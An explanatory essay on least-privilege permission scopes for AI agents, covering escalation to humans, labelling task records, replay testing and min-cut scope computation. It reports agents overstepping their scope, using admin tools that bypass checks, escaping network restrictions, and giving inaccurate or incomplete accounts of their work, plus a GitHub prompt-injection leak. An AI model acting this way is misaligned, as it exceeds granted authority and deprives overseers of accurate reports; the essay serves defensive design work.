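# Choosing minimal permission scopes for AI agents, with escalation to humans

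## What a permission scope is, and what it means to choose one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing an action, carrying it out through other software, reading the result and choosing again. A company that deploys an agent must decide which actions it may take on its own, which need a person's approval, and which it may never take. The agent's scope is the set of permissions it can use without asking anyone. People working in computer security have dealt with a similar question about programs and employees for half a century, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents.

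In this example, whose details and numbers are invented, a shop uses a customer-support agent to read customers' tickets, look up their orders and send replies. Occasionally a ticket calls for a more consequential action, such as issuing a refund, changing a delivery address or deleting an account. The shop must decide how much of this the agent should be able to do alone.

### Agents, tools and credentials

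A language model by itself only produces text. It affects the outside world through tools, which are software functions such as a database query or a payment request. The model receives a description of each tool and writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an order number or an amount. The surrounding program runs the request and returns the result to the model. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this step a tool invocation and argue that permission should be decided at each invocation rather than once at the start. Their definition covers any model request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit information, so looking up an order counts as well as refunding it.

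The order database responds only to callers that present a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that identifies them. Authentication identifies the caller. Authorization then determines whether that caller may carry out a particular request, so an agent with a valid credential can still lack the authority for it. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading orders or issuing refunds.

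An agent can either borrow a user's permissions by running under that person's account, or receive permissions from the organisation under its own identity. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, gives examples of both (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). In it, Huawei Cloud warns that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, runs with the user's permissions directly on the user's machine, so an attacker who takes over the agent takes over the machine. Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity and ties the credential to the environment the agent runs in, so a stolen credential is useless elsewhere.

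Giving the agent its own identity does not solve the problem, though. Suppose a support agent's credential gives access to every order in the shop, because any customer might write in. A customer who is entitled to see only her own orders could then enter someone else's order number and get a stranger's address, because the agent's credential is valid for that order too. Security researchers call an intermediary in this position a confused deputy, because it acts with authority that the person making the request does not have. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the check to establish whose authority a call exercises and for what task. Permissions borrowed from a user include everything that user can do, most of it irrelevant to the task, while permissions issued to the agent tend to combine what all users might need, so somebody has to narrow them in either case.

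### Least privilege, for people and for agents

The rule for cutting down permissions is the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives the classic statement that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage an error or accident can do. The same limit applies to a malicious program.

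Firms have mostly given people broader permissions than each task needs. They attach permissions to roles, so everyone on the support desk can issue refunds, including a clerk who won't handle any today. This is probably because working out the exact permissions for each task could take an administrator longer than the task itself, and a missing permission leaves an employee idle. Firms also have other protections against misuse, since employees work at human speed, usually know when something looks improper, and can lose their jobs.

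Each of these reasons is weaker for agents. An agent can make hundreds of calls before anyone looks, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. Narrow permissions have also become easier to manage, because the agent's calls already pass through software that can log them and can issue or withdraw a permission for a single task.

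Agents also overreach when no attacker is involved. The position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) summarises measurements in which even the strongest model chose wrongly in more than a third of skill-selection requests, and in which behaviour kept to least privilege from start to finish in under 15% of requests. One cause Li and Zhao give is that narrow tools require more arguments, such as which folder or account to use, while broad tools require few, so the most powerful call is often the easiest to write.

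Governments have adopted the principle in guidance. Bengio and colleagues describe it as one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus on agents, and cite two Singaporean agencies, the US standards institute NIST and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also tells deployers not to give agents administrator privileges. None of this guidance is enforceable regulation yet. Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter version than the one firms apply to staff, in which an agent should hold only the minimum permissions for its *current* task, the minimum should change as the task evolves, and expanding the permissions should require explicit authorisation. This favours a task scope, which the organisation sets for a single task and withdraws when the task ends, over a standing scope, which stays the same across all the agent's tasks.

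The same companion report divides the work among three groups. Agent developers build the checks that run before each tool call. Deployers fit the scope to their own operations and decide where an action needs fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms supply isolated environments for agents to run in. The deployer has the hard part, because the instruction to grant only necessary permissions doesn't specify which ones are necessary, and that depends on the tasks.

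### The levels at which a limit can sit

"The agent may issue refunds" is a coarse permission because it grants the whole tool. A finer permission limits the tool's arguments, for example by allowing refunds only on the order that the ticket concerns, and only up to $50. Li and Zhao give the example of two tools, one that reaches a single folder and one that reaches the whole account. An agent could finish the same job with either, so a test that measured only whether the job got done would miss the difference.

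A scope can also limit the data a request returns. An order lookup could return the items and the delivery status but leave out the card number, so the agent never receives it and cannot leak it. A scope can limit how long access lasts, too. The credential for a refund, for example, can expire when the ticket closes. Bengio and colleagues ask for time-limited credentials and single out agents that keep running after the user who authorised them has logged off. For those agents, the organisation has to decide in advance whether the credential expires, passes to someone else or needs renewal.

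Finer limits take more work to write and maintain, because someone has to pick the $50 limit and revisit it when prices rise. They also miss the combined effect of many permitted calls. Reading one order is routine, but an agent that reads every order, one call at a time, has in effect exported the database. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on this kind of aggregation among the main gaps in existing mechanisms.

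Someone choosing a scope can treat finer levels of a permission as separate permissions. For example, the list can include both "refund up to $50" and "refund of any amount", with the second counted as more dangerous.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

A true limit on an agent is a check outside the model that compares each call with what the deployer granted. Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "never refund more than $50", is by far the easiest way to confine an agent, and the model will usually comply. But the instruction is only one of many pieces of text that influence the next call, and if the model produces a $500 refund anyway, nothing in the prompt stops the payment.

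Li and Zhao define an action *a* as over-privileged when *auth(a)*, the authority it exercises, is not a subset of *A*, the authority the user granted. They argue that training cannot ensure that a model keeps its actions within *A*, because *A* is absent from the text the model reads, and that an external check should permit the call, narrow it or pass it to a human. Their argument goes too far, because a deployer can write *A* into the prompt and training can make a model more likely to respect it. Training still cannot guarantee that the model will do so, and OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how much that matters.

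OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. If this large improvement carried over to every later model and every kind of task, one might reasonably rely on instructions for low-stakes work.

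It did not carry over to the next model. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model had also become better at finishing hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A refused permission is also an obstacle to finishing a task, so training a model to persist probably weakens its restraint in some cases.

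OpenAI said it would investigate the regression. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So restraint seems to have returned roughly to its earlier level, while honest reporting had not fully recovered.

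Even the 0% should be read with caution, because it comes from one test that OpenAI built itself. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra with the standard safeguards off. The model sometimes kept attacking targets after testers had told it that anything unlisted was out of scope. A deployer who relies on the prompt alone depends on a rate that varies with the task and can change with the next model update, even if the prompt stays the same.

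External limits fail too. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Still, engineers can find and close such a gap, and the fix then applies to every model behind the same barrier. Training offers no comparable fix. It makes sense to use both training and external limits, but to count only what the external check allows as the agent's scope.

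### The problem in symbols

The shop lists seven permissions that its support agent might hold and gives each a severity weight, a number that ranks how much harm misuse could do.

| Permission | Operation | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | read ticket | 1 |
| b | read order | 1 |
| c | send reply | 2 |
| d | issue refund | 3 |
| e | edit address | 2 |
| f | export customer data | 3 |
| g | delete account | 3 |

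It also has 200 records of past tasks, each listing what the customer asked, what the agent or employee did, and which permissions the work used. It uses these records to work out each task's required set, the smallest set of permissions needed to complete the task. If several minimal sets would work, the required set is the one with the lowest total severity weight.

| Required set | Typical ticket | Past tasks |
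|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | question about an order | 120 |
| a, b, c, e | change of delivery address | 50 |
| a, b, c, d | refund | 24 |
| a, b, c, d, e | refund and change of address | 1 |
| a, b, f | export of customer data | 4 |
| a, c, g | deletion of an account | 1 |

The scope *S* is a set of permissions, and the required set *R(t)* contains the permissions that task *t* needs. Two quantities describe any candidate scope. Its total severity weight, *w(S)*, is the sum of the weights of its permissions. Its coverage, *P(R(t) ⊆ S)*, is the share of tasks whose required set is entirely in *S*.

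With *S* = {a, b, c}, the weight is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the coverage on past tasks is 120/200, or 60%. With all seven permissions, the weight is 15 and the coverage is 100%. But an agent with all seven doesn't need d, e, f and g to answer a simple question about an order. These unneeded permissions are called over-grants, and their total weight is 11. If the shop grants only *S*, a refund ticket has an under-grant, because the task needs d and the shop has withheld it.

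Adding a permission never lowers the coverage but always raises the weight, so the shop has to decide how much coverage it will give up for a lower weight. A common way to do this is to fix a tolerated shortfall ε and look for the scope *S* with the smallest *w(S)* whose coverage is at least 1 − ε.

This statement depends on some assumptions. Adding the weights treats them as amounts, although they begin as a ranking. Exporting customer data and deleting an account both get a 3, but one exposes people and the other destroys records, and it is far from obvious that doing both is exactly twice as bad as doing either. Some pairs are worse than the sum of their weights. *P* is also meant to describe the tasks the agent will meet, but the 200 records cover only tasks that someone has already handled.

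### What is free, what is asked, what is forbidden

A scope, *S*, separates what the agent may do freely from everything else. To decide what happens to the rest, the shop also needs an outer limit, *O*, the set of all permissions that can be granted on request, including those in *S*. The agent may use permissions in *S* freely, needs a human's consent for those in *O* but outside *S*, and may not use those beyond *O* unless the organisation changes its policy. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* draws the same distinctions. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the paper would bar agents from some actions and require explicit human reauthorisation for others.

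If *O* equals *S*, the rule is a fixed envelope. The agent acts freely inside a scope set in advance, and anything outside it is refused without asking a human. If *O* is larger than *S*, the rule is escalation, and a human grants or refuses an action outside the scope.

Suppose the shop lets the agent do a, b and c without approval, requires approval for d, e and f, and forbids g. Of the 200 past tasks, 120 would have run without approval, 79 would have needed a person, and the single account deletion would have been refused. That is a lot of interruptions, and people who face too many requests start to approve them without reading. Allowing e without approval would save the staff 50 of these requests, but the agent could then redirect parcels unsupervised.

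A combination ban forbids an agent from ever holding certain permissions together in one session, no matter who approves, so it can't be written as a list of single permissions. For example, an agent that can both export customer data and send replies can mail the data to a stranger, even if each permission looks tolerable alone. A ban on holding c and f together would have blocked none of the 200 past tasks, since the four exports did not need a reply. For those exports, though, the agent would have had to give up c, which is in the free set, before a human could grant f.

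## Turning past tasks into records of the permissions they needed

The shop's logs list the calls that went through, but someone has to work out which permissions each task needed and label the task record with that required set. Labelling errors affect the scope. If the shop wrongly marks a permission as needed, the agent may end up holding it permanently, and if the shop misses one, the agent will run into refusals.

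### From a log to a labelled record

The shop first has to decide what counts as one task. One customer asked for a refund and a new address in the same ticket. If the shop counts this as one task, it needs a, b, c, d and e together. Splitting it into an ordinary refund and an ordinary change of address would remove the only past case in which the agent needed d and e at once. A sensible rule is that a task lasts as long as the agent would hold the permissions, so if credentials expire when the ticket closes, the whole ticket is one task.

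Next, the shop joins each logged call to the request that caused it. *Pincer* (2026), a system in which a software stand-in for the user decides on an agent's requests for access, does this with the agent's tool-call log. Under the prompt "Summarize my tax documents", it stores the names of the two files the agent read. The most reliable method is probably to attach a ticket identifier to every call, including calls by sub-agents. Matching by time fails when the agent works on two tickets at once. The history in *Pincer* includes every access, whether the user or an automatic check approved it, so it is worth recording which of them approved each one.

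The third step is to map calls to permissions. In the shop this is easy, because each tool has its own permission. With outside services, several permissions may authorise the same call. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables Google and Microsoft publish of the permissions that authorise each call. Of the Google operations that list any permission, 46% accept more than one, and one operation accepts 73. The analyst should therefore record every permission that would have authorised the call, since the one on the agent's credential may be far broader than necessary.

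Then comes the label. For each permission used, a person asks whether the task could have been finished without it. A finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Where is my parcel?" |
| Calls | read ticket; read order (timed out); export customer data; send reply |
| Approved by | nobody; the agent could make all four calls alone |
| Permissions used | a, b, c, f |
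| Required set | a, b, c |
| Reason for the label | a second order lookup would have answered the question |

A language model can draft these labels, but a person has to check them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises AuthBench, a test in which models infer the permissions a task needs before it runs. Leading models left out access that the tasks needed and added access that the tasks didn't need.

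### Checking the labels with a second person

A second person should label a sample of the records without seeing the first person's labels. The simplest measure is the share of records on which the two agree, but this flatters labels for rare permissions, because two people who almost always answer "not needed" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

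Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person says yes. Suppose the two label 50 of the shop's records for whether the task needed d, the refund permission. Both say yes for 5 records and no for 42, the first person alone says yes for 2, and the second alone for 1. They agree on 94% of the records. Chance would produce about 77%, so κ is about 0.73, which is decent but much less impressive than 94%.

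A random sample of 50 would also have a three-in-four chance of missing the shop's only account deletion. So the second person should see every record that involves a rare and dangerous permission, plus a random sample of the rest.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, followed a procedure worth copying. They had a model rate 3,264 tools against written criteria, and one of the researchers checked a sample and used the disagreements to clarify the criteria. An outside rater then scored a fresh sample of 150 tools and agreed on the class (read, write or administer) for 82% of them, with a κ of 0.70. κ doesn't measure the direction of disagreements, but in 20 of the 27 here, the outside rater chose "administer" where the team chose "write". The team's labels therefore probably tend to understate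 how powerful a tool is.

Those ratings concern tools. The nearest figure for required sets comes from FORTIS, a test of whether agents choose more privilege than they need. Xu reports that its annotators agreed on 193 of 200 labels, and that most of the seven disagreements were about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones made up the minimum. The shop should expect more disagreement, because the FORTIS tasks were designed to have a single right answer and its customers' requests were not.

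### Why permissions used are not permissions needed

Agents often choose tools with more authority than a task requires. To measure how often, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and government. Each gives the agent a request and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Any of the six can do the whole job alone, so the agent never needs a high-privilege tool. Two language models and then two human annotators checked the scenarios, and the team discarded those in which a low-privilege tool was insufficient or the difference in privilege was unclear.

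The test also includes temporary failures, such as an unreachable server. The first call to each low-privilege tool fails, and a second call succeeds. Agents get five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool while it still has a low-privilege one to try. Six of the 11 agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one scenario, the agent had to enrol a student in a biology course. After a single "service unavailable" error, it switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses all checks.

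The 30% figure does not predict ordinary operation, where most calls succeed the first time. Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models and, for three of them, added a version without failures. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios; with them, it turned to one too early in 56.6%. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 6.1% to 63.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 13%. For the two Qwen models, then, a high-privilege call in the log usually means that something else had failed.

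Newer models have the same tendency, at least up to the spring of 2026. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on ordinary tool documentation with no privilege labels. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes the over-privilege that *FORTIS* found as substantial.

Suppose the shop's order database timed out on nine order questions and the agent exported the customer's data instead, as in the record above. The raw log would then show f in 13 of 200 tasks (6.5%), when only four (2%) needed it. A ban on holding c and f together would also seem to block those nine tasks, but it would block none of them because they didn't need f.

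### Replaying a task without a permission

The most direct way to settle whether a task needed a permission is to run it again without that permission. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they reset before each run. They define the necessity of a tool *j* for a task *t*, when the agent also has a set *S* of other tools, as

*N*(*j* | *t*, *S*) = P(success with *S* and *j*) − P(success with *S* but not *j*)

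A value near 1 means the task depends on the tool, and a value near 0 means the agent can complete the task without it. Estimating either probability takes several runs because an agent may act differently each time.

One of their examples is an assistant with 47 tools that had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate was 0.93, but fell to 0.05 without the tool for reading cloud files and to 0.08 without the tool for creating bug reports. Removing the tool that executes terminal commands made no measurable difference, even though the agent had used it in 31% of its runs to search the logs. Without it, the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. Granting permissions based on call counts would therefore have given the agent terminal access it didn't need.

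Luo and colleagues also compared ways of predicting whether an agent could still finish a task after losing one or two tools. Predictions based on call frequency were right in 66.8% of tests, those from asking the language model in 72.1%, and those from a predictor trained on replays in 88.7%. When only 20–40% of the tools remained, call frequency was right in 55.4% of tests and the trained predictor in 81.4%. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a stronger model would probably find more ways around a missing tool.

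Replay takes extra runs, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. Removing each used permission in turn from all 200 of the shop's tasks, with five runs per removal, would take about 3,400 runs. The shop can reasonably assume that a, b and c are needed and test only d, e, f and g in the tasks that used them. That is 90 removals, or 450 runs, plus some runs with nothing removed for comparison. Training a predictor, as Luo and colleagues did with 512 runs per benchmark, saves more runs when there are many tools.

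Side effects are a bigger obstacle. Replaying a refund on the live system pays the customer twice, so the shop needs a test copy of its payment, order and email systems, with the data as it stood when the ticket arrived. Test copies also tend to be less varied than live systems. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated tools return a narrower range of results than tools in production, so a permission that looks unnecessary in testing may be needed in production.

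A failed replay also doesn't prove that the task needed the permission, because the agent may have given up. In the rerun by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios under the default prompt. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, received three temporary errors and reported failure, although one retry would have finished the job. Someone has to read the failed runs before changing a label.

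### When several sets would do

Testing each permission by removing it alone can give the wrong answer when two permissions can replace each other. The shop's agent can find a delivery date by reading the order (b) or by exporting the customer's data (f), so each looks unnecessary, but the task fails if both are removed. The shop can avoid this error by leaving a permission out once the task has succeeded without it, and then testing the next. Starting with the heaviest, the shop drops f and finds that it must keep b, which gives {a, b, c} with a weight of 4, compared with 6 for {a, c, f}.

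This shortcut doesn't always find the lightest set. If a task could run with either one permission of weight 3 or two of weight 2, removing the heaviest first would leave the two, with a total weight of 4 instead of 3. For the few tasks where this might matter, the shop can test the alternatives one by one.

Xu shows how common such ties are in real permission catalogues. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had at least two minimal sets, neither of which covered everything the other allowed. On Google's services, 3.2% of tasks did. For example, either of two permissions lets an agent read project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, while the other allows 565, 61 of which do. Which permission counts as smaller depends on whether the organisation worries more about exposure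 or damage.

Severity weights settle the choice between competing permission sets, but the result depends on who sets the weights. Xu ranked the sets by four plausible measures of risk, and for 28.7% of the Google pairs, two of the measures ranked them in opposite orders. I would not read too much into how often ties occur, since the tasks came from the structure of the companies' tables and not from real workloads.

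Either way, the record should list every minimal set the analyst found, so that nobody has to relabel the tasks if the weights change later.

### Gaps and distortions in the records

Even perfect labels cover only what was logged. Many systems log successful calls and drop refused ones, so when a task fails for lack of a permission, the log doesn't show which permission was missing. A sign of this gap is that no record goes beyond the scope the agent had at the time. Logging refusals helps, but it misses tools the deployer hid from the agent, because the agent never tried to call them. For those tools, the tickets the agent passed to staff are a better source.

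Some tasks come up only at certain times of year. If the shop's 200 tickets run from March to May, they include no post-Christmas returns or year-end requests from business customers. If a permission was granted for a reason but never appears in the log, the shop should check with whoever requested it before removing it.

Other tasks never reach the agent because people expect it to refuse. Customers who have learned that it can't change an order will phone instead. Their requests won't appear in the agent's log, but they might appear in the phone log. A burst of new requests just after the shop widens the agent's scope also suggests that the demand already existed.

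Records of human work can overstate or understate the permissions an agent needs. A clerk may open a customer's whole file out of habit when the task requires only part of it. She may also remember the returns policy, so her records won't show that an agent needs permission to look it up. If the agent repeatedly requests permissions in its first weeks that no clerk ever used, the human records were a poor substitute for records of the agent's own work. Running the agent on a sample of the same tickets in a test copy of the system would show these differences earlier.

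Outages and software changes also distort the log. If the use of powerful permissions rises on the same days as tool errors, the shop should label those records with particular care. Changes to tool descriptions can also affect which tools an agent uses. When Parkinson and colleagues added a typical response time, which is unrelated to privilege, to each description, the rate at which DeepSeek-v3.2 turned to a high-privilege tool too early rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. A shift in the log right after a model or tool update may therefore not reflect what customers want. Attackers can plant entries too, so a pattern in the log never proves that a need is legitimate.

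### How fine the list of permissions should be

The labels can only be as precise as the list of permissions behind them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give an example from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A coding agent can reach GitHub through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to agents under a common standard. If the user signs in with a classic token, an older type of credential, and that token has the "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can write, and they work in every repository, or code project, that the user can reach.

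Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools on that repository. With the classic token, however, the record of that task would list the same single permission as the record of a task that rewrites code. Nobody could tell from the records that the first task was harmless, and the shop would have to permit both tasks or neither. The extra access is also dangerous. Researchers have reported an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer, fine-grained token limited to reading the one repository would have stopped it.

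A list of permissions can also be too detailed. The shop has 25 past tasks with refunds. If it splits the refund permission by two ranges of amount, three payment methods and four types of product, it gets 24 permissions with about one record each, so which of them look necessary depends on chance. Labelling tasks also takes longer with a more detailed list, and the two labellers have more to disagree about.

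A workable rule is to split a permission only where the shop would treat the parts differently. Refunds up to $50 and larger refunds should have separate entries if the agent may issue the smaller ones alone but must ask about the larger ones. Refunds by card and by bank transfer can share an entry if the shop would treat them the same way. The log should keep the full arguments of each call, such as the amount and the payment method, so the shop can redraw the list later without collecting new records.

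### How much granted authority goes unused

The best-known measurements of unused permissions predate the wide use of agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2022 study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that automatically build and test code. They also cite a 2023 analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used just 1% of the permissions they held. That figure calls for some caution because Microsoft published it in a post about its own identity-security products. Somebody may also need an unused permission once a year, so the share that could safely be removed is smaller than 99%.

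The closest equivalent for agents is the set of sandbox tests by Luo and colleagues, which covered 325 simulated tasks. Agents completed 79.4% of tasks with every tool available, an average of 45.7, and 78.2% with 9.9 tools, a difference small enough to be chance. At least in simulation, then, agents didn't need nearly four-fifths of the tools. Figures for agents and MCP servers in real use are harder to find, and Xu notes that no public record shows what mix of operations deployed agents perform.

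An organisation with labelled records can measure how much more authority its agent holds than its tasks need. If the shop's agent held all seven permissions, their total weight would be 15, but the average past task would need a weight of only 4.9. About two-thirds of the agent's authority, by weight, would be unnecessary for a typical ticket.

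## Computing the smallest scope that covers past tasks

The simplest way to turn labelled records into a scope is to grant every permission that any past task needed. For the shop, this union of the required sets contains all seven permissions and has a total weight of 15. Only five tickets needed the permissions that account for 6 of those 15 units.

The account deletion is the only task that needs g. Without that task, the union would weigh 12, so a single ticket out of 200 contributes a fifth of the agent's authority. The union also never shrinks as records accumulate, so one mislabelled ticket, or one request planted by an attacker, is enough to add a permission permanently.

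Leaving out every rare permission would also be a mistake. The customer who wanted her account deleted may have had a good reason, and if the agent can't delete it, a person must. So the shop needs to know how much coverage and how much weight each permission adds.

### What each extra permission buys

| Scope | Weight | Tasks covered | Coverage | Tasks gained per added unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
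| a, b, c | 4 | 120 | 60% | 30 |
| a, b, c, e | 6 | 170 | 85% | 25 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 9 | 195 | 97.5% | 8.3 |
| a, b, c, d, e, f | 12 | 199 | 99.5% | 1.3 |
| all seven | 15 | 200 | 100% | 0.3 |

These five scopes form the frontier. For any other scope that covers at least one task, one of these five is at least as good on both weight and number of tasks covered, and better on at least one. For example, {a, b, c, d} weighs 7 and covers 144 tasks, while {a, b, c, e} weighs 6 and covers 170.

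The last column falls steeply. Going from {a, b, c, e} to {a, b, c, d, e} adds 3 units of weight and covers 25 more tickets, while the next 3 units cover only 4 more. The frontier depends on the weights. If the shop worried more about stolen parcels and raised the weight of e from 2 to 4, {a, b, c, d} would join the frontier because it would be lighter than {a, b, c, e}.

### With a fixed coverage target

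Suppose the shop wants the agent to handle at least 90% of past tasks alone. According to the table, the smallest scope that allows this is {a, b, c, d, e}. A computer can find it by checking all 128 possible scopes, but each additional permission doubles that number, and 30 permissions give more than a billion.

Equivalently, the shop must cover at least 180 tasks, and the scope is the union of their required sets, so it needs to find the 180 tasks with the lightest union. When all permissions weigh the same, this is the minimum *k*-union problem. Unequal whole-number weights don't change the problem, since a permission of weight 3 can be treated as three permissions of weight 1 that always appear together.

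The problem is NP-hard, a result that *Local Centrality Minimization with Quality Guarantees* (2024) credits to Vinterbo. So no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Even approximate answers are hard to guarantee. Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev (2016), in *Minimizing the Union*, compare the problem with its better-known opposite, maximum coverage, which means picking *k* sets with the largest union. Fast methods for maximum coverage always reach at least 63% of the best result. For the smallest union of *k* out of *m* sets, the best guarantee Chlamtáč and colleagues could prove is a factor of roughly *m*^(1/4). With 10,000 tasks, that factor is about 10, so the method might return ten times as many permissions as necessary. They also show that no fast method can do much better if a plausible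 but unproven conjecture holds.

An organisation could instead fix the number of permissions and look for the scope that covers the most tasks, but this problem is no easier to solve exactly. *The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* (2016) shows that a fast exact method for it would also solve the minimum-union problem.

These results concern the worst case, and the problem is usually much easier for an actual agent. The shop's 200 tasks have six distinct required sets, so there are only 64 combinations of task types to consider. With a few dozen permissions, a standard optimisation program will probably find the exact answer. The problem is more likely to be hard when an organisation splits its permissions into hundreds of narrow ones.

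### With a price on weight and on uncovered tasks

The problem becomes much easier if the shop gives up the fixed target and instead puts a price on each unit of weight, *p*, and on each uncovered task, *q*. It then looks for the scope *S* that minimises

cost(*S*) = *p* · *w*(*S*) + *q* · (number of tasks not covered by *S*)

The price of an uncovered task depends mainly on what it costs to have a person handle it. Only the ratio of the two prices affects the choice, so *q* can be set to 1. If *p* is 5, {a, b, c, e} costs 30 + 30 = 60, {a, b, c, d, e} costs 45 + 5 = 50, and adding f raises the cost to 61. {a, b, c, d, e} is therefore the best choice, as it is for any *p* between about 1.3 and 8.3. At a *p* of 10, {a, b, c, e} costs less. A rough estimate of *p* is therefore enough for the shop, unless *p* is close to 1.3 or 8.3.

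Operations researchers call this the project-selection problem. A firm chooses among projects that each bring in revenue but need certain tools, and several projects can share a tool. Rhys showed in 1970 how to solve it as a network flow problem, and Picard extended the method to a more general class of problems in 1976. Here the tasks are the projects and the permissions are the tools.

For the shop, with *p* = 5 and *q* = 1, the network looks like this:

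```
source --120--> order question     ==> a, b, c          a -- 5--> sink
source -- 50--> address change     ==> a, b, c, e       b -- 5--> sink
source -- 24--> refund             ==> a, b, c, d       c --10--> sink
source --  1--> refund and address ==> a, b, c, d, e    d --15--> sink
source --  4--> data export        ==> a, b, f          e --10--> sink
source --  1--> account deletion   ==> a, c, g          f --15--> sink

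g --15--> sink
```

Each number is the capacity of an arrow. The capacity of an arrow into a task type is the penalty for leaving those tickets uncovered, and the capacity of an arrow out of a permission is the penalty for granting it. The double arrows, which join each task type to the permissions it needs, have unlimited capacity.

A cut divides the network into two groups, one with the source and one with the sink. Its capacity is the total capacity of the arrows from the source's group to the sink's group. The source's group represents the tasks the scope covers and the permissions it contains. Each task type in the sink's group adds the penalty for leaving it uncovered, and each permission in the source's group adds the penalty for granting it. If a task were in the source's group and one of its permissions were in the sink's group, the cut would cross an unlimited arrow and have infinite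 capacity. In a minimum cut, a task is therefore covered only if the scope contains every permission it needs, and the permissions in the source's group form the scope with the lowest total penalty.

Standard algorithms find this cut by sending as much flow as possible from the source to the sink, because the largest flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. In the shop's network, 20 units can flow from the order questions through a, b and c, 10 from the address changes through e, and 15 from the refunds through d. Only 4 can flow from the exports through f, and only 1 from the deletion through g. The total of 50 equals the capacity of the cut for {a, b, c, d, e}, which proves that no scope has a smaller cut. The scope leaves out f because including it would add 15 to the cut, and covering the tickets that need it would remove only 4.

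This takes little computing time even with thousands of tasks and permissions. The other version is hard because the number of tasks is fixed. Chlamtáč and colleagues note that if the number can vary, a fast, exact method can find the group of tasks that needs the fewest permissions per task.

### Permissions that are useful only together

A shop might try to avoid this computation by ranking permissions by how many tasks use them and granting the most common ones. This happens to work on the 200 past tasks, where adding permissions in the order a, b, c, e, d, f, g produces every scope on the frontier.

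It fails when a common permission is useless without another. Suppose the shop adds four permissions of weight 2 each, and new tickets arrive that need them in addition to a, b and c:

| New permissions needed | Typical ticket | New tickets |
|---|---|---|
| h and i | exchange: reserve stock, create shipment | 30 |
| j | send voucher | 20 |
| k | cancel order | 5 |

If the shop has room for only one of the four permissions, ranking them by frequency would lead it to choose h or i, which have 30 uses each. Neither covers any new tickets alone, whereas j would cover 20. The shop would choose j if it instead added whichever permission covers the most new tickets at each step. But with room for two permissions, it would then add j and k, which cover 25 tickets, when h and i together would cover 30.

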